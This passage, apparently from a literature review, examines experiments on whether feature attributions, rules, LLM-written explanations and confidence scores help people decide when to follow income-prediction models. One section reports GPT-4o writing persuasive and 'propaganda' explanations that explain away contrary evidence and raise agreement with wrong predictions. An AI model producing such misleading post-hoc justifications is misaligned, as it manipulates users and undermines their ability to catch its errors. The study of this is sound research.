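The students then discussed the cases in small groups and wrote 22 reports on how they could have told right predictions from wrong ones. They mentioned the person's attributes most often, followed by the confidence score. They took bars that matched their expectations as evidence that the prediction was right, and mentally adjusted the confidence score when the bars looked odd. One group thought a score was too low because the bars showed that a capital gain had pulled it down, which made little sense to them.

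Students who read bars this way would probably accept the marital status bar for both A and B. But they wrote their reports afterwards, so the reports may not describe how they judged the cases. They also had the score in front of them, so they had little reason to add up the bars.

### What people said while reading the bars

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they used a model's advice. Half predicted incomes and half guessed professions from short online biographies. The income profiles came from 2018 census data instead of the Adult data set, and the $50,000 cutoff was close to the median income.

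Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a set of feature attributions for eight cases. For the other eight, it was two similar examples from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer. To see how people handled the model's mistakes, the researchers chose cases so that it was right on only ten of the 16.

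Participants took three routes to overruling the model:

- They had a strong view of the answer themselves. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they believed that hauling goods pays well.
- They used their knowledge of the attributes to find fault with the explanation, for example because it gave too little weight to age.
- They noticed a limitation of the model, especially a sign that this particular prediction was unreliable.

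Only the last route requires a reader to look at the bars as a whole. A few participants commented when the bars pointed about equally in both directions, but most did not.

#### Income predictions

People were right on 61.1% of the income cases when working alone, 60.6% with attributions, and 71.1% with similar examples. The improvement with examples was not quite statistically significant (p = .07), which is unsurprising with 13 people.

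Attributions seemed to make people more accurate when the model was right (p = .06) and less accurate when it was wrong (p = .09), so the gains and losses cancelled out. But nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so the prediction alone might have had the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the bars had contained a warning. For each case, they calculated the difference between the total lengths of the positive and negative bars, then flagged the quarter of cases with the smallest differences. Readers can use their published counts to compare how often the model was wrong with how often people overruled it.

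| Income trials | Trials | Model wrong | Participant overruled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars nearly cancel | 33 | 20 (61%) | 4 (12%) |
| Bars do not nearly cancel | 71 | 19 (27%) | 12 (17%) |
| Model wrong on both similar examples | 13 | 13 (100%) | 11 (85%) |

The model was more than twice as likely to be wrong when the bars nearly cancelled, but participants overruled it no more often in those trials. They did respond strongly when the model had been wrong about both similar people. The numbers are small, with only 13 participants, and the researchers deliberately included many of the model's mistakes, but the contrast is large.

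Besides being easy to read, the examples included two people's true incomes, which gave readers new evidence about who earns what. An ideal decision-maker would not need this evidence, but most people do not know the income distribution that well.

In eight income trials, a participant who had answered correctly on their own switched to the model's wrong answer after seeing attributions. In five of these, the participant admitted having only a weak view and deferred to the model. In the other three, the participant found the explanation reasonable after looking at only some of the attributes. These trials support the idea that people check whether the model's reasons are sensible, but also suggest that unsure people may follow the model whatever the bars look like.

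A lack of training does not explain much either, since 73% of the 26 participants said that they often used machine learning tools or were experts. The attributions came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case and uses its weights as contributions. Unlike Shapley values, these weights need not add up to the model's output, so an expert might have had good reason not to add them.

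#### Biographies

The biography task had five possible professions, and the software highlighted influential words in colour instead of drawing bars. Working alone, people were right on 60.0% of cases, compared with 64.4% with attributions and 71.2% with similar examples. Only the improvement with examples was statistically significant (p = .04). When the model was wrong, people were significantly less accurate with attributions than alone (p < .01). Some said the highlights led them to scan the coloured words and skip the rest of the text.

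Near-cancellation of the attributions was again a sign that the model might be wrong, but it seems to have had little effect on participants. The attributions nearly cancelled in 21 of the 39 trials in which the model was wrong, but in only 10 of the 65 in which it was right. Participants reached the correct answer in 5 of those 21 trials, compared with 4 of the 18 trials in which the model was wrong and the attributions did not nearly cancel.

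After both tasks, 11 of the 26 participants said they preferred attributions and 10 preferred examples. Seven of the 11 who preferred attributions had been more accurate with examples. Some participants also asked for a confidence score with each prediction.

### Overload, inattention and chart design

The evidence that the bars overload people is weak. Weerts and colleagues asked students to rate the mental effort of the income cases on a nine-point scale. The average was 4.81 with bars and 4.74 without, which the researchers judged equivalent. That model used only five attributes, so the charts were small. In a second experiment, 57 people judged predictions about school grades based on 13 attributes, and the bars again did not significantly increase reported effort.

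People in that experiment also paid attention to the bars. They gave a written reason after each judgement, and in several cases they mentioned an attribute more often when its bar was long. For one student, 11 of the 29 people who saw the bars mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. The bars drew attention to individual attributes, but that does not show how the attributes combine. Inattention may still have mattered for Zhang and colleagues' participants, who worked online and were not asked to explain their answers.

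No study described here compared different ways of drawing the same attributions. A designer could place the bars end to end, starting at the base value, so that the last one finishes at the total. Readers would not have to add up the bars, but they would still need to know that a total of 0.15 means 54% and a total of 1.85 means 86%. If the designer also printed the percentage, the chart would include a confidence score.

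### Explaining the confidence score itself

Another option is to show the score and explain why it is high or low. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, did this with counterfactual explanations, which describe how an outcome would change if some attributes were different. Their software looks for the profile closest to the original whose confidence score crosses a chosen threshold while the predicted income stays the same.

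They defined confidence differently from Zhang and colleagues, as the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. If P is the probability of one answer, the score is |2P − 1|, which runs from 0% to 100%. Profile A would score 72% and profile B 8%. In one of their examples, the model predicts a low income for a married 63-year-old service worker with a score of 57.8%. If the same person were a manager, the score would fall to 30.1%. On the usual scale from 50% to 100%, the last two scores are 79% and 65%.

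Le and colleagues recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk for an experiment with the Adult data and split them evenly into three groups. One group saw counterfactuals in a table, another saw a graph of how the score changed with one attribute, and a control group saw no explanation. In each of ten questions, participants saw three similar people with the same predicted income and chose the one whose prediction the model was most confident about. They gained one point for a correct choice and lost two for a wrong one, and could also answer that they did not have enough information.

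Both explained groups scored higher than the control group. The effect size, a rank correlation, was 0.41 for the table (p = .005) and 0.62 for the graph (p < .001). A randomly chosen person from the table group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the control group about 70% of the time, and a person from the graph group would do so about 81% of the time. The difference between the table and the graph was not significant (p = .13). In a parallel experiment, 90 other people answered questions about which employees would leave a company, and the effects were larger (0.85 and 0.87).

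The researchers also reported that both explanations increased people's trust in the income model, as measured by a questionnaire. The table's result is doubtful because an effect size of 0.21 with 30 people per group would give a p-value of about .16, but the reported value is below .001. The reported value would make sense if the analysis had counted each person's eight ratings as separate observations, though this is inferred from the published numbers. The graph's effect, 0.51, is large enough to be significant however the ratings were counted.

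*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) analyses the reasons participants gave for their choices. Many wrong answers on the income questions came from reading the explanation backwards, even though it was designed to explain confidence. For numerical attributes such as age, this accounted for 23 of the 24 classified errors in the table group and 9 of 11 in the graph group.

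These experiments do not show that counterfactuals help people decide when to follow a model, because participants did not predict incomes and the researchers left the effect on decisions to future work. The control group also saw no confidence scores, while the other groups saw scores for several similar profiles before choosing the highest. The scores alone could account for much of the improvement.

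### A probability as a reason

Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, offer a philosophical account of why a stated probability is easier to use than a chart. They start from how people normally learn from experts. If a doctor is confident in a diagnosis, that confidence is usually a reason to believe it. A sentence giving a model's confidence likewise makes a claim that can be true or false, and the listener can use it directly as a reason for or against the prediction.

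In the example, the message that Zhang and colleagues used would read "9 times out of 10" for A and "5 times out of 10" for B. Those numbers alone give a reader a good reason to accept A's prediction and almost none to accept B's. Someone reading an attribution chart has to work out the model's confidence before having such a reason, so Dorsch and Moll call these charts "epistemically opaque".

The argument is plausible, but "opaque" is too strong. Bars give people reasons, and Chen and colleagues' participants rejected some predictions because they disagreed with an attribute's weight. But these reasons concern how the model reached its answer, and they can mislead. In four income trials, a participant who had answered correctly on their own abandoned that answer after seeing attributions, even though the model agreed with it. This happened mainly because they disagreed with some detail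 of the explanation.

The evidence for the argument is also weaker than Dorsch and Moll suggest. They attribute part of the confidence score's success to its sentence format, but Zhang and colleagues never compared a sentence with another way of presenting the same number. They also write that counterfactuals raised accuracy and switch percentage in the experiments by Le and colleagues, but Le and colleagues measured neither.

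A simpler explanation for the same results is that a confidence score leaves the reader nothing to calculate. An experiment could test this by giving one group a sentence stating the score and another the bars with their total converted to a percentage underneath. If both groups were equally selective about when to follow the model, the missing total would be the main problem with the bars. If the group with bars still did worse, the bars would be distracting people from the percentage.

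## What do explanations change in larger income-prediction experiments?

Two experiments with about 300 people each tested whether explanations improve predictions about income, and neither detected a gain in accuracy over showing the AI's prediction alone. In one, explanations also made people follow the AI more often, apparently even when it was wrong. Neither experiment used feature attributions, so the results are only indirect evidence against attributions. The best evidence for attributions comes from other tasks, such as predicting a model's answers or finding its faults.

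### Anchor rules with 300 people

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk. Half predicted incomes from the Adult data, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In each half, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor explanation.

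An anchor explanation is an if-then rule that is enough to fix the model's prediction. For a married manager, it might be "if married and a manager, then above". To find such a rule, the software varies the person's other attributes and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A rule counts as an anchor if:

P(the model gives the same prediction, given that the rule holds) ≥ τ

Here τ is a high threshold, such as 95%, for how consistently the model gives the same answer, not how often that answer is right. Profile B in the earlier example had a 54% chance of a high income, so the model could give the same answer for 95% of the people who fit B's rule and still be wrong about 46 of every 100 people like B.

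To address two drawbacks of the income task, the researchers moved the income line to $88,000, the value of the 1994 cutoff in 2020 dollars, and showed participants equal numbers of people above and below it. Each participant completed 10 practice trials and 50 test trials, and learned after each answer whether it was correct. The model, a small neural network, was right on 84% of the income trials on average. Participants with AI advice saw it before they answered, so there is no record of what they would have answered alone.

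On the income task, people who saw the prediction were more accurate than people working alone (p < .01), and so were people who saw the prediction with a rule (p < .001). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups with AI advice (p = .28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, they could have credited the rules with an improvement that came mostly from the prediction.

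The rules may still have a modest benefit. The published statistics imply that people with rules were three or four percentage points more accurate than people with the prediction alone, though the researchers do not report this estimate. With 50 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. The p-value is also corrected for multiple comparisons. Uncorrected, it would be about .13 if the correction covered the three income groups, or about .035 if it covered every pair among all six groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one.

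On the reoffending task, neither kind of advice made a significant difference. The model was right on 69% of those trials and people working alone on 64%, so always following the model would have improved accuracy by only about five percentage points.

### Following the AI, confidence and speed

The rules had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI (p = .62). People agreed with it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the gap was wider for income predictions than for reoffending predictions. Seeing a rule did not significantly change these patterns.

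The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that people could partly recognise the AI's mistakes. But a person who ignored the AI would produce a gap too. If this person were right 65% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with 65% of its correct predictions and 35% of its wrong ones. Without a first guess from each participant, the experiment cannot show whether people recognised the AI's mistakes or just knew something about incomes.

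Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. People who saw only the prediction were slightly more confident than people without AI (p < .03), and adding the rules did not increase confidence further. Confidence was fairly well calibrated, since people tended to be right more often when they gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48 within individuals).

Response times did not differ significantly between the three conditions, which may mean that many people barely read the rules. Comments afterwards suggest that some did read them, since 34 of the 100 people who saw rules across both tasks mentioned using the AI, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions.

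Of the 100 people who had AI advice on incomes, only one was more accurate than the AI, and that person had seen rules. The AI made about eight mistakes in each person's 50 trials. To beat it, a person had to correct more of those mistakes than the number of correct answers they overruled. On the reoffending task, where the AI was less accurate, 10 of the 50 people who saw only its prediction beat it, compared with 3 of the 50 who saw rules.

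These results are only indirect evidence about attribution bars, because an anchor rule lists a few conditions but omits the weights, total and opposing evidence that a bar chart shows. Readers therefore cannot work out the confidence score from the rule. At most, a long rule might suggest low confidence, since the software probably needs more conditions to hold a prediction steady when it is close to 50%.

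Bars could therefore help where rules do not. But if people use bars mainly to check whether the model's reasons sound sensible, as the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues suggests, they may use rules in much the same way. The result for rules would then be a fair guide to the effect of bars.

### Explanations written by a language model

Three of the same researchers later tested explanations written in prose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people on Prolific, another online platform for paid studies. Half used the Adult data to predict whether people earned more than $108,000, a threshold adjusted for inflation, and half predicted whether secondary school students would pass a course.

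GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, produced both the predictions and the explanations. One group saw only the prediction. The other three groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive, or written in response to a prompt asking for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". There were two tasks and four conditions, with 40 people in each group.

The researchers took the profiles from a set they had already used in experiments on uncertainty displays. They kept only profiles for which GPT-4o gave the same prediction under all three prompts, so that the groups saw different text but the same advice. On the full set of 58 income profiles, the model was correct 72% to 76% of the time. Each participant judged 20 profiles, half of them above the income threshold, and the explanation appeared word by word before the participant could answer.

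The researchers preregistered the prediction that people would follow the AI more and become less accurate as the text became more persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = .44), nor did self-confidence calibration.

Agreement with the AI differed between conditions (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = .03), but it did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more than people who saw only the prediction, by about 0.45 standard deviations (p = .03). The increase with the mildly persuasive text was slightly smaller, about 0.37 standard deviations, and was not significant (p < .09). Agreement fell again with the propaganda text, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

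An exploratory analysis suggests why more agreement did not bring more accuracy. Agreement with the AI's wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with its correct ones. The researchers show this pattern in a graph without a significance test, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in agreement. An equal rise on both kinds of trial would still have improved accuracy slightly, because the AI was right more often than wrong, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

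People took longest to answer after reading the propaganda text, even though the timer started only when the whole text was visible. Fewer people beat the AI with the two persuasive texts (23% and 24%) than with the neutral text (31%) or the prediction alone (30%), but these differences were not significant.

#### Whether the text came from attributions

The prompt gave GPT-4o a person's profile and asked for a yes-or-no prediction followed by an explanation. It included no feature attributions. GPT-4o was therefore explaining why its answer was plausible, and the reasons it gave may not be the ones that produced the answer.

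In one published example, GPT-4o predicted an income above the line for a 28-year-old married manager with a college degree who works 28 hours a week. The short hours are evidence against that prediction, and an attribution chart could show them as a bar pointing the other way. All three texts mention the hours but explain them away. The neutral text says that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, the persuasive one suggests a high hourly wage, and the propaganda version presents the short week as a strategic choice. None of them gives a reader much reason to doubt the prediction.

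Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by David Martens and others in which a language model turned Shapley value attributions into stories. People understood the model's reasoning much better with the stories than with the raw values, but they did not agree with its decisions any more or less often. This result is closer to the question about attributions, though it does not show whether people followed the right predictions.

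The rise in agreement in the 2026 experiment may also have had little to do with the content of the explanations. No group read irrelevant text of the same length, and people who were given explanations had to wait, with the prediction on the screen, until the text was complete. Random heatmaps also increased agreement in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment.

GPT-4o was no longer a current model when the researchers published. They gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the texts differed between conditions in broadly similar ways, but they did not test the newer texts on people.

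### Predicting what the model will answer

The strongest result in favour of attributions on the Adult data comes from *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output for a new case. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with the Adult data and others with film reviews.

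Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, students saw a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output after some attributes changed, once without explanations and once with them.

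The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on half of them. A student who always gave the person's true income would therefore have matched the model only 50% of the time. Before seeing any explanations, students working with tabular data predicted the model's output correctly about 71% of the time. After they saw explanations, their accuracy changed as follows.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | p |
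|---|---|---|---|
| LIME attributions | +11.3 | 2.4 to 20.1 | .014 |
| Steps to a case with the opposite prediction | +5.3 | −4.8 to 15.4 | .271 |
| Anchor rules | +5.0 | −3.6 to 13.6 | .234 |
| Similar prototype case | +1.7 | −8.4 to 11.8 | .711 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | −10.0 to 10.6 | .952 |

Only the LIME attributions produced a significant improvement. This is encouraging, but the confidence intervals are wide because only a few students tested each method. Hase and Bansal ran ten such comparisons, five on each kind of data, and a p-value of .014 would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. On the film reviews, LIME improved accuracy by only one point. The gap between LIME and anchor rules on the Adult data could easily be due to chance.

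The LIME display also contained more than the bars that Zhang and colleagues used. Students saw the five most important attributes with their weights, the starting value, the sum of the weights and the model's predicted output. The display may have helped partly because it included the total, which people reading bars seem not to work out for themselves. But the combined display also included LIME and produced almost no improvement, so extra information may have got in the way.

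Even a reliable improvement in simulatability would not show that attributions help people decide when to overrule a model. Suppose a student learns that a model almost always predicts "above" for married managers. The student can then correctly predict its answer for a married manager who earned $30,000 without knowing that the answer is wrong. In an income-prediction experiment, the model's answer is already on the screen, so predicting it doesn't help. To find a mistake, a person needs to know something about incomes that conflicts with the way the model reached its answer.

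Knowing how a model works could still help a person who has that knowledge, but Hase and Bansal did not test this second step.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME received the highest average rating on the Adult data, 5.4 out of 7. But across all the methods, a student's ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly on the counterfactual test, so researchers can't use such ratings to find out which explanations work.

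### Finding faults in a model

Attributions might also help the people who build models. A data scientist checking a model before it goes into use has more time than a volunteer judging single profiles, and can look at attributions for thousands of people at once. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), using a version of the Adult data in which they had planted faults.

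Researchers watched 11 data scientists explore the data and a trained model. Five used the standard software package for Shapley values, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each attribute, so a user can plot each effect directly. All of them had a tutorial on their tool and answered questions about the model. The researchers counted how many participants identified each problem.

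| Problem | How the researchers introduced it | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Data out of date | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Improving the model from a few errors | Showed explanations for 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled missing values | Changed age to 38 for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant attributes | Included education both as a label and as a number | 3 of 11 |
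| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |

Attributions can reveal the age fault, but confidence scores cannot. Because the researchers gave many high earners the age of 38, the model learned that being 38 makes a high income much more likely. A plot of age's contribution for many people shows a sharp spike at 38. Confidence scores would probably look well calibrated on test data with the same fault. Yet only four of the 11 data scientists found it, even though one question was directly about age and income.

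The high scores in the table are weaker evidence about the tools, because people can see without a chart that a model trained on 1994 data may not work today. The experiment also had no group without a tool, so it cannot show how many problems people would have found from the data alone.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They concluded that people trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards approving a model even after noticing something suspicious about it. Some did so even when the researchers replaced the explanations with nonsense, although more experienced people did this less. If professionals misread Shapley charts after a tutorial, volunteers on Mechanical Turk are unlikely to do better after a short introduction.

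The two studies give limited support for attributions. Attributions may help people learn how a model behaves and can reveal a fault that affects many predictions, but neither study measured whether people followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones.

### Language models in place of participants

No experiment described so far has compared the prediction alone, Shapley bars and a confidence score in a large sample. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked whether language models could replace them. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models adapted versions of five published experiments, including Chen and colleagues' income task.

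The researchers prompted each model to act as a participant, and it answered 416 income questions in each of three conditions: without AI advice, with a prediction and LIME attributions, and with a prediction and two similar examples. They compared only how the conditions ranked by accuracy, because earlier work suggested that language models reproduce the order of human results better than the exact size of those results.

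They explain when this should work with a simple condition. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average scores in two conditions, and let e₁ and e₂ be the language model's errors in estimating them. The model is certain to put the conditions in the right order if:

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|

The errors can be large as long as they are similar in both conditions. The wider the gap between people's scores, the more the errors can differ.

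In the human experiment, people did ten points better with examples than alone, but only half a point worse with attributions than alone. Even a small difference in a language model's errors could therefore reverse the order of attributions and working alone. One more correct answer in the 104 human trials with attributions would also have reversed it.

All 14 models had a positive rank correlation with the human order, and four reproduced it exactly. This is limited evidence of agreement, because with three conditions and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and half of all possible orders give a positive value. Nine of the models scored 0.5, meaning they swapped two neighbouring conditions. For six of the 14 models, the confidence interval included negative values.

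Like the original, the income experiment had no prediction-only condition. Kenny and colleagues could not obtain the original cases, so they reconstructed similar ones from the Adult data, which language models may have seen in training. They argue that memorised answers would raise accuracy equally in every condition, though this holds only if the model still has room to improve.

The models received the attributions as numbers in text, which is a more serious problem for the question about bars. A language model may easily add up a list of numbers, which people seem not to do with bars, or may ignore the list for reasons unrelated to human attention. Its accuracy would be a poor guide to how a volunteer uses a chart.

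Kenny and colleagues suggest using language models to narrow down a list of possible explanations before testing the most promising ones on people. They do not claim that the models can replace human participants. This approach is most useful when the explanations are very different and the expected effects are large. The effect of adding attributions to a prediction is probably small, so detecting it will still take a large experiment with people.

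## Does showing uncertainty lead to more correct income predictions?

Showing uncertainty probably leads to more correct income predictions, but the gain is small. Zhang and colleagues found that a confidence score made people more selective but not more accurate. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which people who saw how sure the AI was answered correctly slightly more often than people who saw only its prediction. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it came from pooling three tasks, only one of which was income prediction. Researchers who added explanations to a confidence score detected no further gain.

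### Three tasks and three conditions

All four researchers had worked on the anchor-rule experiment, which found no detectable benefit from showing rules with the prediction. To test an uncertainty display, they recruited 445 people on Prolific. Each person did one task: predicting incomes from the Adult data, judging the credit risk of German bank customers, or predicting whether school students would pass a course. Each task had three groups of about 50 people. One group had no AI, one saw a prediction, and one saw the prediction with a graphic showing a single probability.

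For each task, the researchers chose 50 cases, balanced between the two possible answers. The AI was right on 88% of the census cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the student cases. Participants did eight practice trials and then judged 40 of the 50 cases. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 and then learned whether they were right. They did not make an initial guess before seeing the AI's information.

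### Where the uncertainty figures came from

The AI was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case by asking a series of questions about its attributes. To estimate how sure the forest was about a case, the software took three steps:

1. It made 100 copies of the case and added a little random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.
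2. It ran every copy through the forest and recorded 100 probabilities.
3. It took the 95% interval of those probabilities as the uncertainty range.

Suppose a model gives slightly altered copies of one profile probabilities of a high income between 70% and 84%. The prediction is the same for every copy, and the model's confidence is fairly high. A range from 51% to 55% is narrower, but every probability in it is close to 50%. The width of the range shows how sensitive the model's estimate is to small changes in the profile, and its position shows how likely a high income is according to the model.

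The researchers checked these figures with the Brier score, which measures how far probabilities are from what happened:

B = (1/n) × Σ (y − pᵢ)²

Here y is 1 if the person earned more than the cutoff and 0 if not, pᵢ is the probability of a high income for copy i, and n is the number of copies. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose four copies give probabilities of 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% that a person has a high income. If the person does, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.045. If the person has a low income, the squared errors are 0.81, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.49, and the score is 0.645. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

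The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means a forecaster gets the best average score only by giving the true probability. If an event happens 80% of the time, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, one of 90% scores 0.17 and one of 100% scores 0.20. Lower scores are better, so exaggeration makes the score worse.

Marusich and colleagues plotted the score for 100 census cases and found that it separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with the dividing line near 0.25. They took this as evidence that the uncertainty figures were good, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees this pattern. When the AI is right, every copy that favors the same answer as the original gives the true answer more than 50% probability, so its squared error is below 0.25. By the same reasoning, the squared error is above 0.25 when the AI is wrong.

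An overconfident model would pass the same check. If a model were right on 88% of cases but gave every prediction a confidence score of 99%, its right predictions would score 0.0001 and its wrong ones 0.98. The plot would look even cleaner, even though the confidence scores would be much too high. Testing calibration requires comparing confidence scores with the share of correct predictions across many cases, as Ma and colleagues did for their model.

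### Why the known answers matter

Marusich and colleagues also used the Brier score to choose between methods. The random forest alone scored better than a combination of the forest, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. This is a sensible use of the score, but it requires knowing the true answers. They acknowledge that, without known answers, their approach "would be reckless and naive".

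A lender doesn't know whether a new applicant will repay, so it would have to test such a system on past applicants. New applicants may differ from them, and the system's probabilities could then be less accurate than they were in the test. Marusich and colleagues warn that weaker uncertainty estimates might not improve decisions at all. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, found that people solving logic puzzles gained much less from confidence labels that did not match the AI's accuracy. The gain that Marusich and colleagues measured is therefore probably larger than a designer should expect in practice.

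### How large the gain was

Accuracy differed strongly between the three conditions (F(2,436) = 84.11, p < .001), mostly because people without AI did much worse than the others. People who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people without AI (t(436) = 9.91, p < .0001), and people who also saw the uncertainty display were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction (t(436) = 2.36, p = .049). The last p-value is corrected for comparing three pairs of conditions and would be about .02 without the correction.

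The effect sizes here are rough estimates from the t statistics, because the paper does not report any. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, and adding the uncertainty display raised it by another 0.27. The 95% confidence interval for the display's effect runs from about 0.05 to 0.5, so the true gain could be close to zero or moderately large.

If people's scores within a group had a standard deviation of six to ten percentage points, this would mean the display added about two or three percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer in 40. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points on a 40-question test. Response times did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .14), so there is no clear evidence that the display worked by slowing people down.

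Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy better with the uncertainty display. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted whether an answer was right from the person's confidence rating, the task and the condition. Higher ratings went with more correct answers in every condition, most strongly with the uncertainty display and least strongly without AI. The whole model explained only about 10% of the variation in accuracy, so a person's rating was still a weak guide to whether a particular answer was right. People may also have copied the display into their own rating, choosing 5 when it showed high certainty and 2 when it showed low certainty. Their confidence would then match their accuracy better even if they had learned nothing about the case.

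### The census data alone

The paper pools all three tasks when it compares the uncertainty display with the prediction alone, so its results don't show whether the display helped on income predictions. Its data and code are public, so anyone could test the income task separately.

A census-only comparison would probably be inconclusive. With about 50 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. If the display's true effect on income predictions equalled the pooled estimate of 0.27, the comparison would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it. We would learn very little from a nonsignificant result, and a significant one would probably overestimate the effect.

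Despite the pooled result, the uncertainty display may not help on the census task. Both the AI and the participants were most accurate on that task, so the display had fewer mistakes to prevent. The credit task had more room for improvement.

### Ranges, needles and dot plots

In the second experiment, Marusich and colleagues tested whether the form of the display matters, using 600 people and the same three tasks. Half the participants saw a single probability, and half saw the distribution of probabilities from the noisy copies. The researchers drew each either as a needle on a scale or as a dot plot. For a distribution, the needle showed only a uniform range, whereas the dots also showed which values were most common.

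The researchers expected people to do better with the distribution than with the single value, and best with the dot plot of the distribution. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the single value and the distribution (F(1,588) = 0.28, p = .60) or between the needle and the dot plot (F(1,588) = 0.16, p = .69). These null results are fairly strong, since with 300 people on each side the data are compatible only with differences of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in either comparison. Self-confidence calibration did not depend on the display either.

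The distribution might not help because participants have to choose one of two answers, and the best choice depends on which is more likely. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of a high income, the best answer is "above" whether the display shows 70% or a range from 60% to 80%. The range would matter more if participants could ask for more information or pass the case to someone else.

In the abstract of the revised paper, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2024) wrote that the second experiment had found benefits across a variety of displays. That claim goes further than the design allows, because everyone in the second experiment saw an uncertainty display. The experiment could show that the four displays worked about equally well, but only the first experiment tested whether showing uncertainty was better than showing the prediction alone.

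### How many people beat the AI

Few participants in either experiment were more accurate than the AI on the 40 cases they judged. The counts below combine the three tasks.

| Display | People | More accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone (experiment 1) | 150 | 2 (1.3%) |
| Prediction with uncertainty (experiment 1) | 148 | 7 (4.7%) |
| Single value, needle (experiment 2) | 150 | 8 (5.3%) |
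| Single value, dot plot (experiment 2) | 150 | 8 (5.3%) |
| Distribution, needle (experiment 2) | 150 | 11 (7.3%) |
| Distribution, dot plot (experiment 2) | 150 | 7 (4.7%) |

The researchers call these analyses exploratory and suggest that showing uncertainty may help more people beat the AI. The difference between two people and seven beating it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .10 in an exact test). The groups in the second experiment had similar rates to the uncertainty group in the first, which makes a real effect more plausible, but the researchers recruited the two experiments' participants separately.

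Even with the uncertainty display, more than nine in ten people did no better than the AI. Marusich and colleagues think this is because people and the AI had the same information.

### Why the 2020 experiment found no gain

The 2020 experiment's result is compatible with that of Marusich and colleagues, who cite it as a sign that uncertainty information may not help people make decisions. If the score's true effect were 0.27 standard deviations, the 2020 experiment, with 36 people on each side of the comparison, would have detected it only about one time in five. Marusich and colleagues had about 150 people in each condition.

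The AI was also more accurate in the newer experiment, so following it more often helped people more. Suppose people working alone are right 65% of the time, as in the 2020 study, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. An AI that is right 75% of the time will be right in 62% of disagreements, and one that is right 88% of the time will be right in 80%. Each switch to the AI's answer adds 0.24 correct answers on average with the weaker AI and 0.60 with the stronger one.

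An uncertainty display could therefore raise accuracy on the newer census cases just by making people more willing to follow the AI, even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes. Marusich and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and response times, but not how often people agreed with the AI. Their result shows that the display helped people answer correctly, but not that they relied on the AI more appropriately.

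The two teams also chose their cases differently. Zhang and colleagues took equal numbers from each confidence band. This does not disturb calibration, because the cases with a score of 80%, for example, are still a fair sample of all such cases. Marusich and colleagues balanced their cases by true answer, which can disturb calibration.

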